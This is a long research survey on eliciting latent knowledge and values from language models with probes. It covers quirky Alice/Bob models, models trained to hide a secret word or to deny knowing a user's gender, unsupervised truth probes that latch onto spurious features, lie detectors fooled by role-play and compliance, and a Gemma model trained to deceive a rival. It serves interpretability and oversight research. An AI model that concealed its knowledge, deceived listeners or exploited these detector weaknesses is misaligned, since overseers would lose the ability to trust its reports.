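In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built an early test. They trained eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false. Repeating the training for each of 12 such tasks produced 96 models.

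Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to track either one. They tested the probes on Bob's prompts, where the two can differ. To measure which one a probe had learned, they took the gap in AUROC between a probe trained on Bob's answers and one trained on Alice's, and calculated how much of that gap each probe recovered.

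The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap in AUROC. It was logistic regression on the activations from two copies of each prompt, one ending in each possible answer. When Mallen and colleagues trained it only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75 per cent. The gap ran from 0.53 to 0.87 on average, so recovering 75 per cent of it means an AUROC of just under 0.8. The result varied by task, from 81 per cent for addition to 40 per cent for science questions, with subtraction at 49 per cent.

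The models evidently represented the correct answer even when they were about to give Bob's. A probe trained directly on the correct answers in Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 in Alice's. Probes transferred most reliably in the middle layers. In later layers, it became harder to predict whether a probe would match the truth or the model's output.

These results are encouraging for simple readouts, but all seven methods tested were linear, so the results don't show that simplicity explains their success. Linear probes can also learn the wrong target, as one of Jayabahu's did. Mallen and colleagues had to use questions whose answers people know, because otherwise they could not have scored the probes. Their hard questions test whether a probe transfers to harder cases, not whether it can translate concepts that people lack.

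They also tried a method that doesn't require choosing the right reporter. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual each new set was by comparison. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, without using any examples of false answers. People can use such a method to identify answers they shouldn't trust, but not to find the right ones.

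More recent tests use models that conceal something. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. They could recover the word both by questioning the model and by analysing its activations.

Later that year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One family, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In the most effective techniques, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue it, which often revealed the secret without any reading of activations. These secrets are easy to state in a few words, so the experiments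 test whether researchers can overcome a model's concealment, which is a different problem from translating its concepts.

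## Whether simplicity can identify what a system values

Researchers can check a readout of a planted secret or of a statement about a city against a known answer, but they have no known answer for a model's values. They can ask the model what it prefers or watch what it chooses, but a model with different preferences might give the same answers and make the same choices.

Checking whether the diamond is in the vault is in one respect easier than identifying what a system values, because the diamond is either there or not, and more cameras might reveal which. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour is not enough to determine its preferences. They wrote about AI systems that infer what people want from what people do, but the argument applies to any agent. They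 also show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into two parts. Its reward function R assigns each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. Its planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy π, which specifies an action for every situation. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π. They assume an observer who knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so further observation would add no information.

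Suppose Ann eats salad at home and cake at parties. Each row of this table is an explanation that fits this behavior, and the numbers are her rewards under that explanation.

| Explanation | Salad at home | Cake at home | Salad at a party | Cake at a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sociable | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
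| Sociable, negated | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The rational Ann always picks the highest reward, and she gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does. The anti-rational Ann always picks the lowest reward, and her rewards are the negatives of the rational Ann's. The indifferent Ann would behave as she does whatever her rewards were. Armstrong and Mindermann call these three explanations degenerate and can construct them for any policy.

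The sociable explanation, which a friend might give, is that Ann prefers salad but at parties eats what everyone else is eating. Its negation is that Ann prefers cake, but at home she does the opposite of what she wants, and at parties she still eats what everyone else is eating.

An AI assistant would act differently depending on which explanation it accepted. It would bring Ann salad at the party if it thought she was sociable, and cake if it thought she was rational. If it thought she was anti-rational, it would try to make her swap her meals.

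### The theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, K(p, R), which is the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner p and the reward function R. Running the planner from the simplest compatible explanation on its reward function gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate explanations. For the rational one, the extra code defines a reward function that gives 1 to any action that matches the policy and 0 to any other, and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward.

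There are four such conversions. Three produce the degenerate explanations, and the fourth negates the planner and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if no conversion F adds more than c bits to any explanation:

K(F(p, R)) ≤ K(p, R) + c

In a c-reasonable language, two results follow:

- Each degenerate explanation is within c bits of the simplest explanation compatible with the behaviour.
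- Every compatible explanation (p, R) is within c bits of its negation (−p, −R). The bound holds in both directions because negating twice restores the original.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't calculate c. They assume it is small in any sensible language because the conversions are so short, though it could be enormous in a contrived language.

Even a small c could matter, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. Ten extra bits make an explanation about a thousand times less likely. The prior would reliably favour the sociable Ann over her negation if negation always added ten bits, but there is no reason to expect it to, because an instruction to pick the lowest reward is about as short as one to pick the highest.

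Other measures of complexity don't help much. The indifferent explanation runs as fast as the policy, so a penalty on computation time doesn't exclude it. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent explanation, whose reward is always zero. Limiting only the planner's complexity favours the rational and anti-rational explanations, whose planners are trivial. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three, but it allows a mixture that is indifferent in some situations and rational in the rest.

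### Whether the sensible explanation is more complicated

The theorem shows that the degenerate explanations are close to the simplest possible, but not that the sensible explanation is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, arguing that a sensible explanation has to specify every bias precisely. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. An explanation that settles all of this contains a lot of information that the behaviour doesn't. In a talk for a general audience, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational".

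Critics reply that the sensible explanation could be very complex and still be the simplest, because human behaviour is complex. If one process in Ann's brain values salad and another copies her friends, the shortest program for her behaviour might contain both. The degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer, since they are built from that program. Critics add that the same argument would undermine physics. One could explain the history of the universe with initial conditions that list everything that will happen and laws that do nothing, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of physics.

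One answer is that the universe seems to have laws that hold whatever the initial conditions, whereas it would be surprising if people had a reward function in their heads that they tried to maximise. If the brain isn't divided into a planner and a reward, the shortest program for its behaviour probably won't be either. The critics' point is still a good objection to the conjecture, which rests on plausible arguments and not on a proof, but it doesn't affect the result about negation.

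### Looking inside the system

The theorem concerns an observer who sees only behaviour, while a probe reads a system's internals. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to consider whether internals would help. Alice calls with a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he has been betting so confidently.

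Her algorithm could settle the question. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above 0.5. The other estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5.

This works only if the observer knows what the variables mean. Suppose he finds an unlabelled number that depends on the cards, and sees that Alice calls when it is above 0.5. Labelling it "chance of winning" implies that Alice wants the money, while labelling it "chance of losing" implies that she wants Bob to win, which is the negated explanation again. He could compare the number with how the hands turn out. If Alice usually wins when the number is high, the second label implies that her beliefs are reliably backwards. Almost anyone would reject it for that reason, but doing so assumes that an agent's beliefs mostly match the world.

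Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without a function that takes the model and returns the person's beliefs and preferences. Armstrong later distinguished three levels of knowledge. Black-box knowledge covers what an agent does in every situation. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm that produces the behaviour. Structured white-box knowledge also includes labels for the algorithm's parts, such as "beliefs" and "preferences".

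Armstrong thinks that simplicity is a good guide for inferring an algorithm from behaviour, but a bad one for deciding which parts of the algorithm to label "beliefs" and "preferences". For example, one could give those labels to two tiny parts that only pass signals along, and call everything else the "action selector". This labelling is simpler than a sensible one because it doesn't have to specify where the real boundaries are.

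The reply is that a system's internals limit which explanations can be true. In the theorem, a planner and a reward function only have to produce the right behaviour. An observer with access to internals can also require the reward to correspond to something the system computes. If Ann's brain assigns salad a higher value even at parties and a separate process overrides it, the rational explanation is false. A separate component for preferences can also make a description shorter. For example, when two hockey teams change ends, an observer who described their aims separately from their tactics only has to update which net each team is attacking.

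This reply works if the system has a component that represents its preferences. But "preferences" might be a summary that observers calculate from many parts of the system, none of which represents a preference by itself. In that case, there would be no representation of preferences for a simple readout to detect, and an expressive readout would compute the summary itself.

The theorem as proved therefore does not apply when researchers have access to internals, but they still need assumptions about what counts as a preference. Armstrong suggests, for instance, that preferences should change more slowly than beliefs. He considers it an open question whether a few such assumptions would be enough.

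### Linear probes for utility

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences inside language models with linear probes. They first asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked each question with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), fitted so that

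P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

matched the choices as closely as possible. Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Finally, Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict these averages and variances from the activations for each outcome. Each probe input covers only one outcome, so the probe can't simply detect which of two options the model is about to choose. In larger models, the probes predicted choices on test pairs almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices did. The researchers concluded that the models represent utilities internally.

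The formula already contains a planner, though. It assumes that the model picks the outcome with the higher utility, apart from random noise. If we flip the sign of every μ and assume instead that the model picks the outcome with the lower utility, the probabilities stay the same. A probe w·h + b for the first set of utilities becomes −w·h − b for the second. The two probes have the same accuracy, rank and weight size, so limiting any of these can't separate what a model likes from what it dislikes. Researchers choose the first reading because they assume that the model isn't anti-rational, which is surely reasonable but isn't something the probe can confirm.

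### A preference vector

A probe can also predict a model's utilities by reading a direction that tracks how people rate outcomes. Most people would rank falling poverty above an asteroid impact, so such a direction would predict many of the model's choices. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) designed several tests for this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*.

In one experiment, researchers had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to complete. They calculated utilities for 6,000 tasks from these choices, then used 4,000 of the tasks to train a linear probe to predict the utilities from each model's activations. On new tasks, the correlation between the predictions and the utilities was 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the training data, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872.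 A probe trained on a separate model that only encodes text did worse in every comparison, so the activations of Gemma and Qwen contain useful information beyond a good description of the task.

The strongest evidence comes from changing the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics, and wrote replies in which the model, Gemma, carried out each task. When Gemma was in its usual role as an assistant, the probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 points lower on average than the harmless ones. When the prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe scored them 1.15 points higher. The text-encoding probe scored the harmful tasks lower in both roles, by 3.23 points for the assistant and 1.01 for the evil character. If the first probe's direction had represented what people generally approve of, its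 scores should not have reversed.

They also tested whether Gemma uses the direction by adding the vector to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. As they moved from the most negative strength to the most positive, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. Random directions of the same size had no effect, but they chose the range of strengths after inspecting the results. The best layer for changing the preference was layer 23, while the best for reading it, judged by how well the probe generalised, was layer 32.

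These results are good evidence that Gemma's choices depend on something close to this direction, but what the direction represents is less clear. The same intervention overrides the model's refusals of harmful requests, so the direction might represent willingness to do a task. The probe also separates true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, those gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82. A direction trained only on preferences between tasks would therefore work fairly well as a truth probe, and a truth probe might be measuring something like approval.

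Gilg and colleagues also found that the same intervention had no comparable effect on Qwen. Probes trained on Qwen's usual assistant barely worked on a version the team had fine-tuned to be a sadist, and vice versa. Several probes at right angles to one another predicted preferences well on tasks like the training tasks, so restricting the readout to a single direction did not identify a unique one, and the team claims only that such a direction exists.

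### Whether choices show values

All these probes learn from utilities that researchers calculate from a model's choices, so any problems with those choices also affect the probes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. The versions might range from a treatment that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. They compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes. If a model has coherent preferences, improving an outcome should never make the model choose it less often.

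| Model | Series with no reversals, without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are, and that coherence doesn't simply increase with scale. The test is strict because one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had an independent 5 per cent chance of a dip, only about 74 per cent of series would pass. Other language models wrote the series and checked their order, so a model with unusual but consistent values could also fail. Still, Mazeika and colleagues had reported that in the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a preference cycle. That result evidently does not guarantee consistency when the outcomes change slightly.

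Wording can also affect a model's choices. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two logically equivalent descriptions of a vote in which individual and group interests conflict. The same option received 4.3 per cent of the votes under one description and 68.8 per cent under the other. Mazeika and colleagues, however, found that utilities stayed stable when they translated or rephrased the questions.

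A preference might also affect only the answers to questions about preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in answer to more than 60 per cent of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that models did no better work when offered an outcome they had said they preferred in return for good work than when offered one they disliked or nothing at all. A probe could predict a model's stated preferences perfectly and still reveal little about what the model would do on other tasks.

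### A model's picture of human values

A model can represent what people value without valuing it, just as a novelist can describe a murderer's desires in detail without sharing them. A language model trained on human writing has had to predict what many kinds of people want.

Some preference probes are about this second kind of knowledge. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trains linear probes on pairs of replies, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. The probe reads the difference between the two replies' final activations and is trained to predict the label, not the model's own choice. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that models already encode preference information before fine-tuning, and uses probes to label more training examples.

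In 2020, John Wentworth suggested in *Alignment By Default* how such a representation could make an AI system safe without any special effort. His argument has two steps:

1. A powerful model trained only to predict data learns a representation of human values, and something short can point to it.
2. When developers then train the system on imperfect examples of good behaviour, training finds that it can score well by using this representation directly.

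Wentworth gave the whole outcome a probability of about 10 per cent. He thought the first step was likely because of his natural abstraction hypothesis. He has since clarified that he expects the things people care about to be natural concepts, but is agnostic about whether "human values" is one.

The first step would weaken Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture. Armstrong accepts that dividing behaviour into preferences and biases is simple for anyone who already has a human understanding of other minds, but complicated otherwise. Human writing is full of judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, so a language model may have learned much of that understanding. A probe might then need only a few thousand weights to find that division, even if specifying it from scratch would take an enormous program. Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes the opposite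 case, in which a system's concepts are so alien that a faithful translation of human ones might not fit inside it.

A short pointer to human values would still be hard to distinguish from pointers to related concepts. A model that represents what people value probably also represents what they say they value, what they reward in a chatbot, and what a polite assistant would say. Each may be equally easy to read with a linear probe, and they agree on most of the examples people would think to label. Where they disagree, the labels follow what people say or reward, so the training data would favour the wrong concept. Christiano and colleagues hoped to define a system's goals partly from honest answers to factual questions, which would reduce the need to find values inside the model. Someone would still have to decide which facts matter.

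## Whether simple truth probes avoid spurious signals

These arguments leave researchers divided on four questions: whether a simple readout avoids signals that merely correlate with truth, whether a more expressive one transfers better to new situations, whether a powerful readout recovers what a model represents or produces an answer the model doesn't represent, and whether causal tests can replace a limit on complexity. On the first question, a limit can make the problem worse, because a penalty on large weights can lead a probe to track the correlate instead of the truth.

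### When the simpler probe is the wrong one

Suppose a layer encodes whether each statement is true, as 1 or −1, and whether most people believe it, as 3 or −3. In the training data the two always agree, so true statements lie at (1, 3) and false ones at (−1, −3). A researcher wants a probe that scores true statements at 1 or more and false ones at −1 or less. Each of these three probes does that.

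| Probe | Weights | Sum of squared weights | Score on a false but popular statement, (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| Belief only | (0, 0.33) | 0.11 | 1 |
| Truth only | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |

The probe with the smallest weights relies mostly on popular belief and labels the false but popular statement true. The probe that reads only truth labels it correctly, but its penalty is ten times as large. All three probes are linear and use one direction, so limiting function class or rank doesn't favor any of them. The difference of means doesn't help either, because it points in the same direction as (0.1, 0.3).

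If the model encoded truth as ±3 and belief as ±1, the smallest weights would be (0.3, 0.1) and the probe would classify the false but popular statement correctly. The penalty leads the probe to put the most weight on whatever the model encodes most strongly, which may not be truth.

One extra example can fix the problem here. If the researcher adds the statement at (−1, 3) to the training data and labels it false, the smallest weights that fit all the labels are (1, 0). Real activations are noisier, so the fix would take more than one such example. The researcher also has to know that the statement is false.

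### A correlate that the probe doesn't need

One might expect a probe to ignore a correlate when it can classify every training example perfectly without it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a linear probe will still use the correlate under these conditions:

- The activations are fixed, centred on zero, and divide cleanly into numbers that change when the concept changes and numbers that don't.
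- A weighted sum of the concept's own numbers separates the training examples perfectly.
- Training selects the probe with the largest margin, meaning the boundary that lies furthest from the nearest examples. This is the same as choosing the smallest weights in the example above. Logistic regression approaches this probe if it trains long enough on separable data.
- Take the ideal probe, which uses only the concept's own numbers. On the examples closest to its boundary, a weighted sum of the other numbers also separates the labels.

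The proof starts from the ideal probe and gives the other numbers a little weight. This moves the closest examples further from the boundary, and the remaining examples are far enough away that the change doesn't bring them too close. The margin grows, so training selects the new probe over the ideal one.

Training data in which truth and belief sometimes disagree may not be enough to stop the probe from relying on belief, because the correlation has to hold only for the examples nearest the boundary. Suppose the training data also include false but popular statements whose falsehood the model encodes very strongly, at (−10, 3), and true but unpopular ones at (10, −3). The smallest weights are now about (0.18, 0.27). The probe classifies every training statement correctly, but it still gives the false statement at (−1, 3) a score of 0.64 and classifies it as true. The useful counterexamples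 are those whose truth or falsehood the model encodes weakly.

The theorem shows that the correlate gets some weight, but not how much. Kumar and colleagues provide evidence about the amount from an experiment on a classifier that decides whether one sentence contradicts another. Contradictions often contain negation words such as "never", but the team had trained this classifier not to rely on them. They trained a linear probe to detect the negation words, deleted the direction it used from the activations, and repeated the process with new probes on what remained. If the probes had relied only on features of negation, the deletions would not have harmed the classifier. But its accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probes' training data, and did not when they were uncorrelated. The probes had evidently been using features of contradiction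 to detect negation.

### Training a probe without labels

Labels cause part of this problem, because people can label only what they know and may label popular falsehoods as true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues therefore proposed a linear probe trained without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They expected few other features inside a language model to show this kind of consistency.

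The method takes a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It records the activations for both versions. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, so that the probe cannot simply read the last word. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two versions, training minimises the average of

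[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises this. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and probabilities of 1 and 0, which are both consistent and confident, give zero.

Probabilities of 0 and 1 also give a loss of zero, so the loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate on the test data, though they also describe a way to choose between them without labels.

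The study tested six models on ten datasets. The probe was 71.2 per cent accurate on average, excluding one model that had already been trained on most of the datasets. The models' own answers were 67.2 per cent accurate after adjusting them to make both options equally common. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent.

The paper's most interesting test put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. These had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. So on at least one model, a linear probe trained without labels stayed accurate when the model's output got worse.

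### Features that pass the consistency test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, show that consistency is far too weak a requirement to identify knowledge. Take any feature h of a question that is either 0 or 1, for example whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

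so the probe has a perfect loss, although it says "yes" to a question exactly when the number of letters is even. Their second theorem starts from any trained probe and constructs another with the same loss and whatever answers one likes. It uses a slightly corrected version of the loss.

Neither theorem assumes a limit on what the probe can express. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may be unable to express one of these arbitrary classifiers, and that training may not find it. This supports using simple probes, because given enough questions, a linear probe can use the number of letters only if the activations encode it in a suitable form. But a linear probe can still learn any feature that the model encodes along a direction, and the experiments show that it can easily learn one of these instead of the answer.

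In one experiment, researchers asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative. They used both normal prompts and prompts that ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. They trained contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods that also use no labels. One finds the direction along which the activation differences between the positive and negative versions of each prompt vary most, and the other divides the activations into two clusters. All three methods classified the reviews well on the normal prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50 per cent when the random words were added. The two simpler methods mostly identified the word instead, and so did many of the contrast-consistent probes, some with 100 per cent accuracy. The contrast-consistent probes differed from one another only in their random starting weights.

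Real prompts don't end with "Banana", so another experiment added a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A model trained to follow instructions showed the same pattern clearly only when Alice repeated herself emphatically. The probes may not have been tracking a belief, since a feature that detects whether Alice's word matches the proposed answer would produce the same results.

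In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice classifying other texts by topic but didn't state her view of the text in question. She classified them correctly except for texts about companies, which she deliberately misclassified because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer on new company texts, while doing well on other topics. The two simpler methods mostly gave the correct answer.

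Labelled logistic regression worked well in all these experiments, so the correct answer was always available to a linear probe. The unlabelled methods found something more prominent instead. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the same point about the subtraction step, which removes the most salient difference between the two versions of a question, but the next most salient difference may not be knowledge.

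The consistency requirement may not explain the original successes of contrast-consistent search. Farquhar and colleagues found that this method agreed with a simpler one, which uses the direction of greatest variation and ignores consistency, more often than the two methods' accuracies would predict. They also cite Scott Emmons's calculation, based on Burns and colleagues' own results, that the simpler method was 97 to 98 per cent as effective as contrast-consistent search.

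Burns has suggested that if a model contains only a few features that behave like truth, researchers could list them all and work out which one represents what the model itself knows. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are only a few. Representing the beliefs of political groups, religions, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and each set is roughly consistent. Adding more laws of logic to the loss would exclude "Banana" and "Shed", but not the beliefs of a person who is coherent and wrong.

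### Negation

Probes trained on labelled data can also fail on changes as small as adding "not". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested a probe design by Azaria and Mitchell on LLaMA 30B. These probes are four-layer neural networks, so the results show how probes behave when they aren't restricted to being linear.

| Test statements | Accuracy across three late layers (%) |
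|---|---|
| Scientific facts, affirmative | 81–83 |
| The same kind of facts, negated | 37–41 |
| Negated facts, after training on affirmative facts and negated statements about companies | 53–60 |

The probes in the top two rows were trained on other topics, with almost no negated statements. They transferred well to the new topic, but they did worse than guessing on statements with "not" added. The extra training in the last row helped surprisingly little. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not much beyond it. However, only 550 of the more than 16,000 training statements for the last row were negated, so a probe could misclassify them and still fit the training data well.

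Marks and Tegmark's linear probes did better. After training on affirmative and negated statements about one topic, they worked on both kinds of statement about other topics. Together, the two studies show that extra capacity doesn't by itself keep a probe from picking up spurious signals, but they used different models and layers, so they don't show that linear probes handle negation better than neural networks.

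In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explain why probes trained on affirmative statements fail. They approximate the activation vector of a statement as

μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P also separates true statements from false ones, but with the opposite sign when the statements are negated.

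For affirmative statements, the part that depends on truth is τ(t_G + t_P), so the difference of means points along t_G + t_P. For negated statements, the same part is τ(t_G − t_P). The gap between true and false negated statements along the learned direction is therefore proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The gap is negative whenever t_P is the longer vector, and the probe then gets negated statements backwards. The example of truth and popular belief has the same structure. This also fits Poulis and colleagues' results for the early layers of Llama, where the reversing direction was stronger.

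The remedy is to estimate both vectors together by least squares, using equal numbers of statements on each topic, and then use t_G. At layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 on a mix of affirmative and negated statements. It also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German statements, none of which were in the training data. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. Their full classifier was 94 per cent accurate both on factual statements and on lies the models generated in scenarios resembling role-play.

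The readout in this solution is still linear, but the researchers knew which correlate to look for, collected statements that separated it from truth, and gave it its own vector.

### Role-play and obedience

Other correlates remain after that treatment. von Klinski and colleagues tested published lie detectors on language models playing 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *1984*. Three models answered 1,486 questions, each once as an ordinary assistant and once in character. For example, the assistant says the Moon landing was real, while the conspiracy theorist says the government filmed it in Hollywood.

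It is debatable whether a model playing a character is lying. The researchers count an answer as false if it contradicts what the same model consistently says as an assistant, because the answer can mislead a user whether or not it is a lie. A probe that tracked the character's beliefs would therefore fail, even if the model in some sense held those beliefs at the time.

When each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, most detectors did reasonably well. But a detector could succeed in that test by recognising the prompt, because every false answer came after an instruction to play a character. It could also read likelihood, since the true answer was the more probable one in about 83 per cent of pairs. So the researchers placed both answers after the same character prompt. They then built a separate test for each of three suspected correlates:

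- **Likelihood.** A game in the prompt awards points for wrong answers, which makes the wrong answer more probable.
- **A character's belief.** The prompt says that Nora privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, and that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct reply is (13), which breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong reply is [11], which obeys it.

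The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the earlier detectors and a new one the team trained, all of them linear.

| What the probe trained on | Own prompt | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, affirmative and negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
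| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The compliance column has the most striking results. About nine times in ten, the top row's probe ranks a false statement that follows instructions above a true one that doesn't, even though it was trained on both negated and affirmative statements, which protects it from the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found. On this model, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on compliance, and the exception scored far below chance on two of the other four tests.

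The new probe uses much the same training data as the one in the top row. The important addition is a set of questions preceded by an order such as "No matter the question, always answer with No." Each question comes with both possible answers, labelled as correct or incorrect, so obedience and likelihood now favour the false answer. On Gemma 4, another of the three models, this probe scored 0.988 under the shared character prompt, while the probe trained only on facts scored 0.215. Both probes are single directions in the same activation space, so the difference comes from the training data, not the linear limit.

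A probe that passes the three tests can still fail. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all of them but scored 0.171 under the shared character prompt. It must have picked up some other correlate, and von Klinski and colleagues expect that many remain unidentified. Results may also not carry over from one model to another. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt scored 0.032 on compliance for Llama and 0.989 for Gemma 3.

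### When truth and the expected answer coincide

Jayabahu studied a related confusion in a more controlled setting, the game in which a model reports a secret bit truthfully to an ally and reverses it for a rival. He trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it deceived the rival every time. A probe trained on conversations with the ally scored an AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer when he tested it on conversations with the rival, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on conversations with both listeners scored 1.000 on the same activations. The first probe's score alone could therefore mislead a researcher into thinking that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

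In this game, the true bit is the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer and the listener's role. A linear probe cannot compute it from those two features, so the probe's score shows that the activations contain something more. An expressive probe with the same score would not show this, because it could compute the exclusive-or itself.

They may contain only a copy of the prompt, which states the bit. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model must infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. On a Gemma model instructed to deceive the rival, the probe trained on both listeners stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. That delay is evidence against simple copying, although this model did not deceive as reliably as the one trained with rewards.

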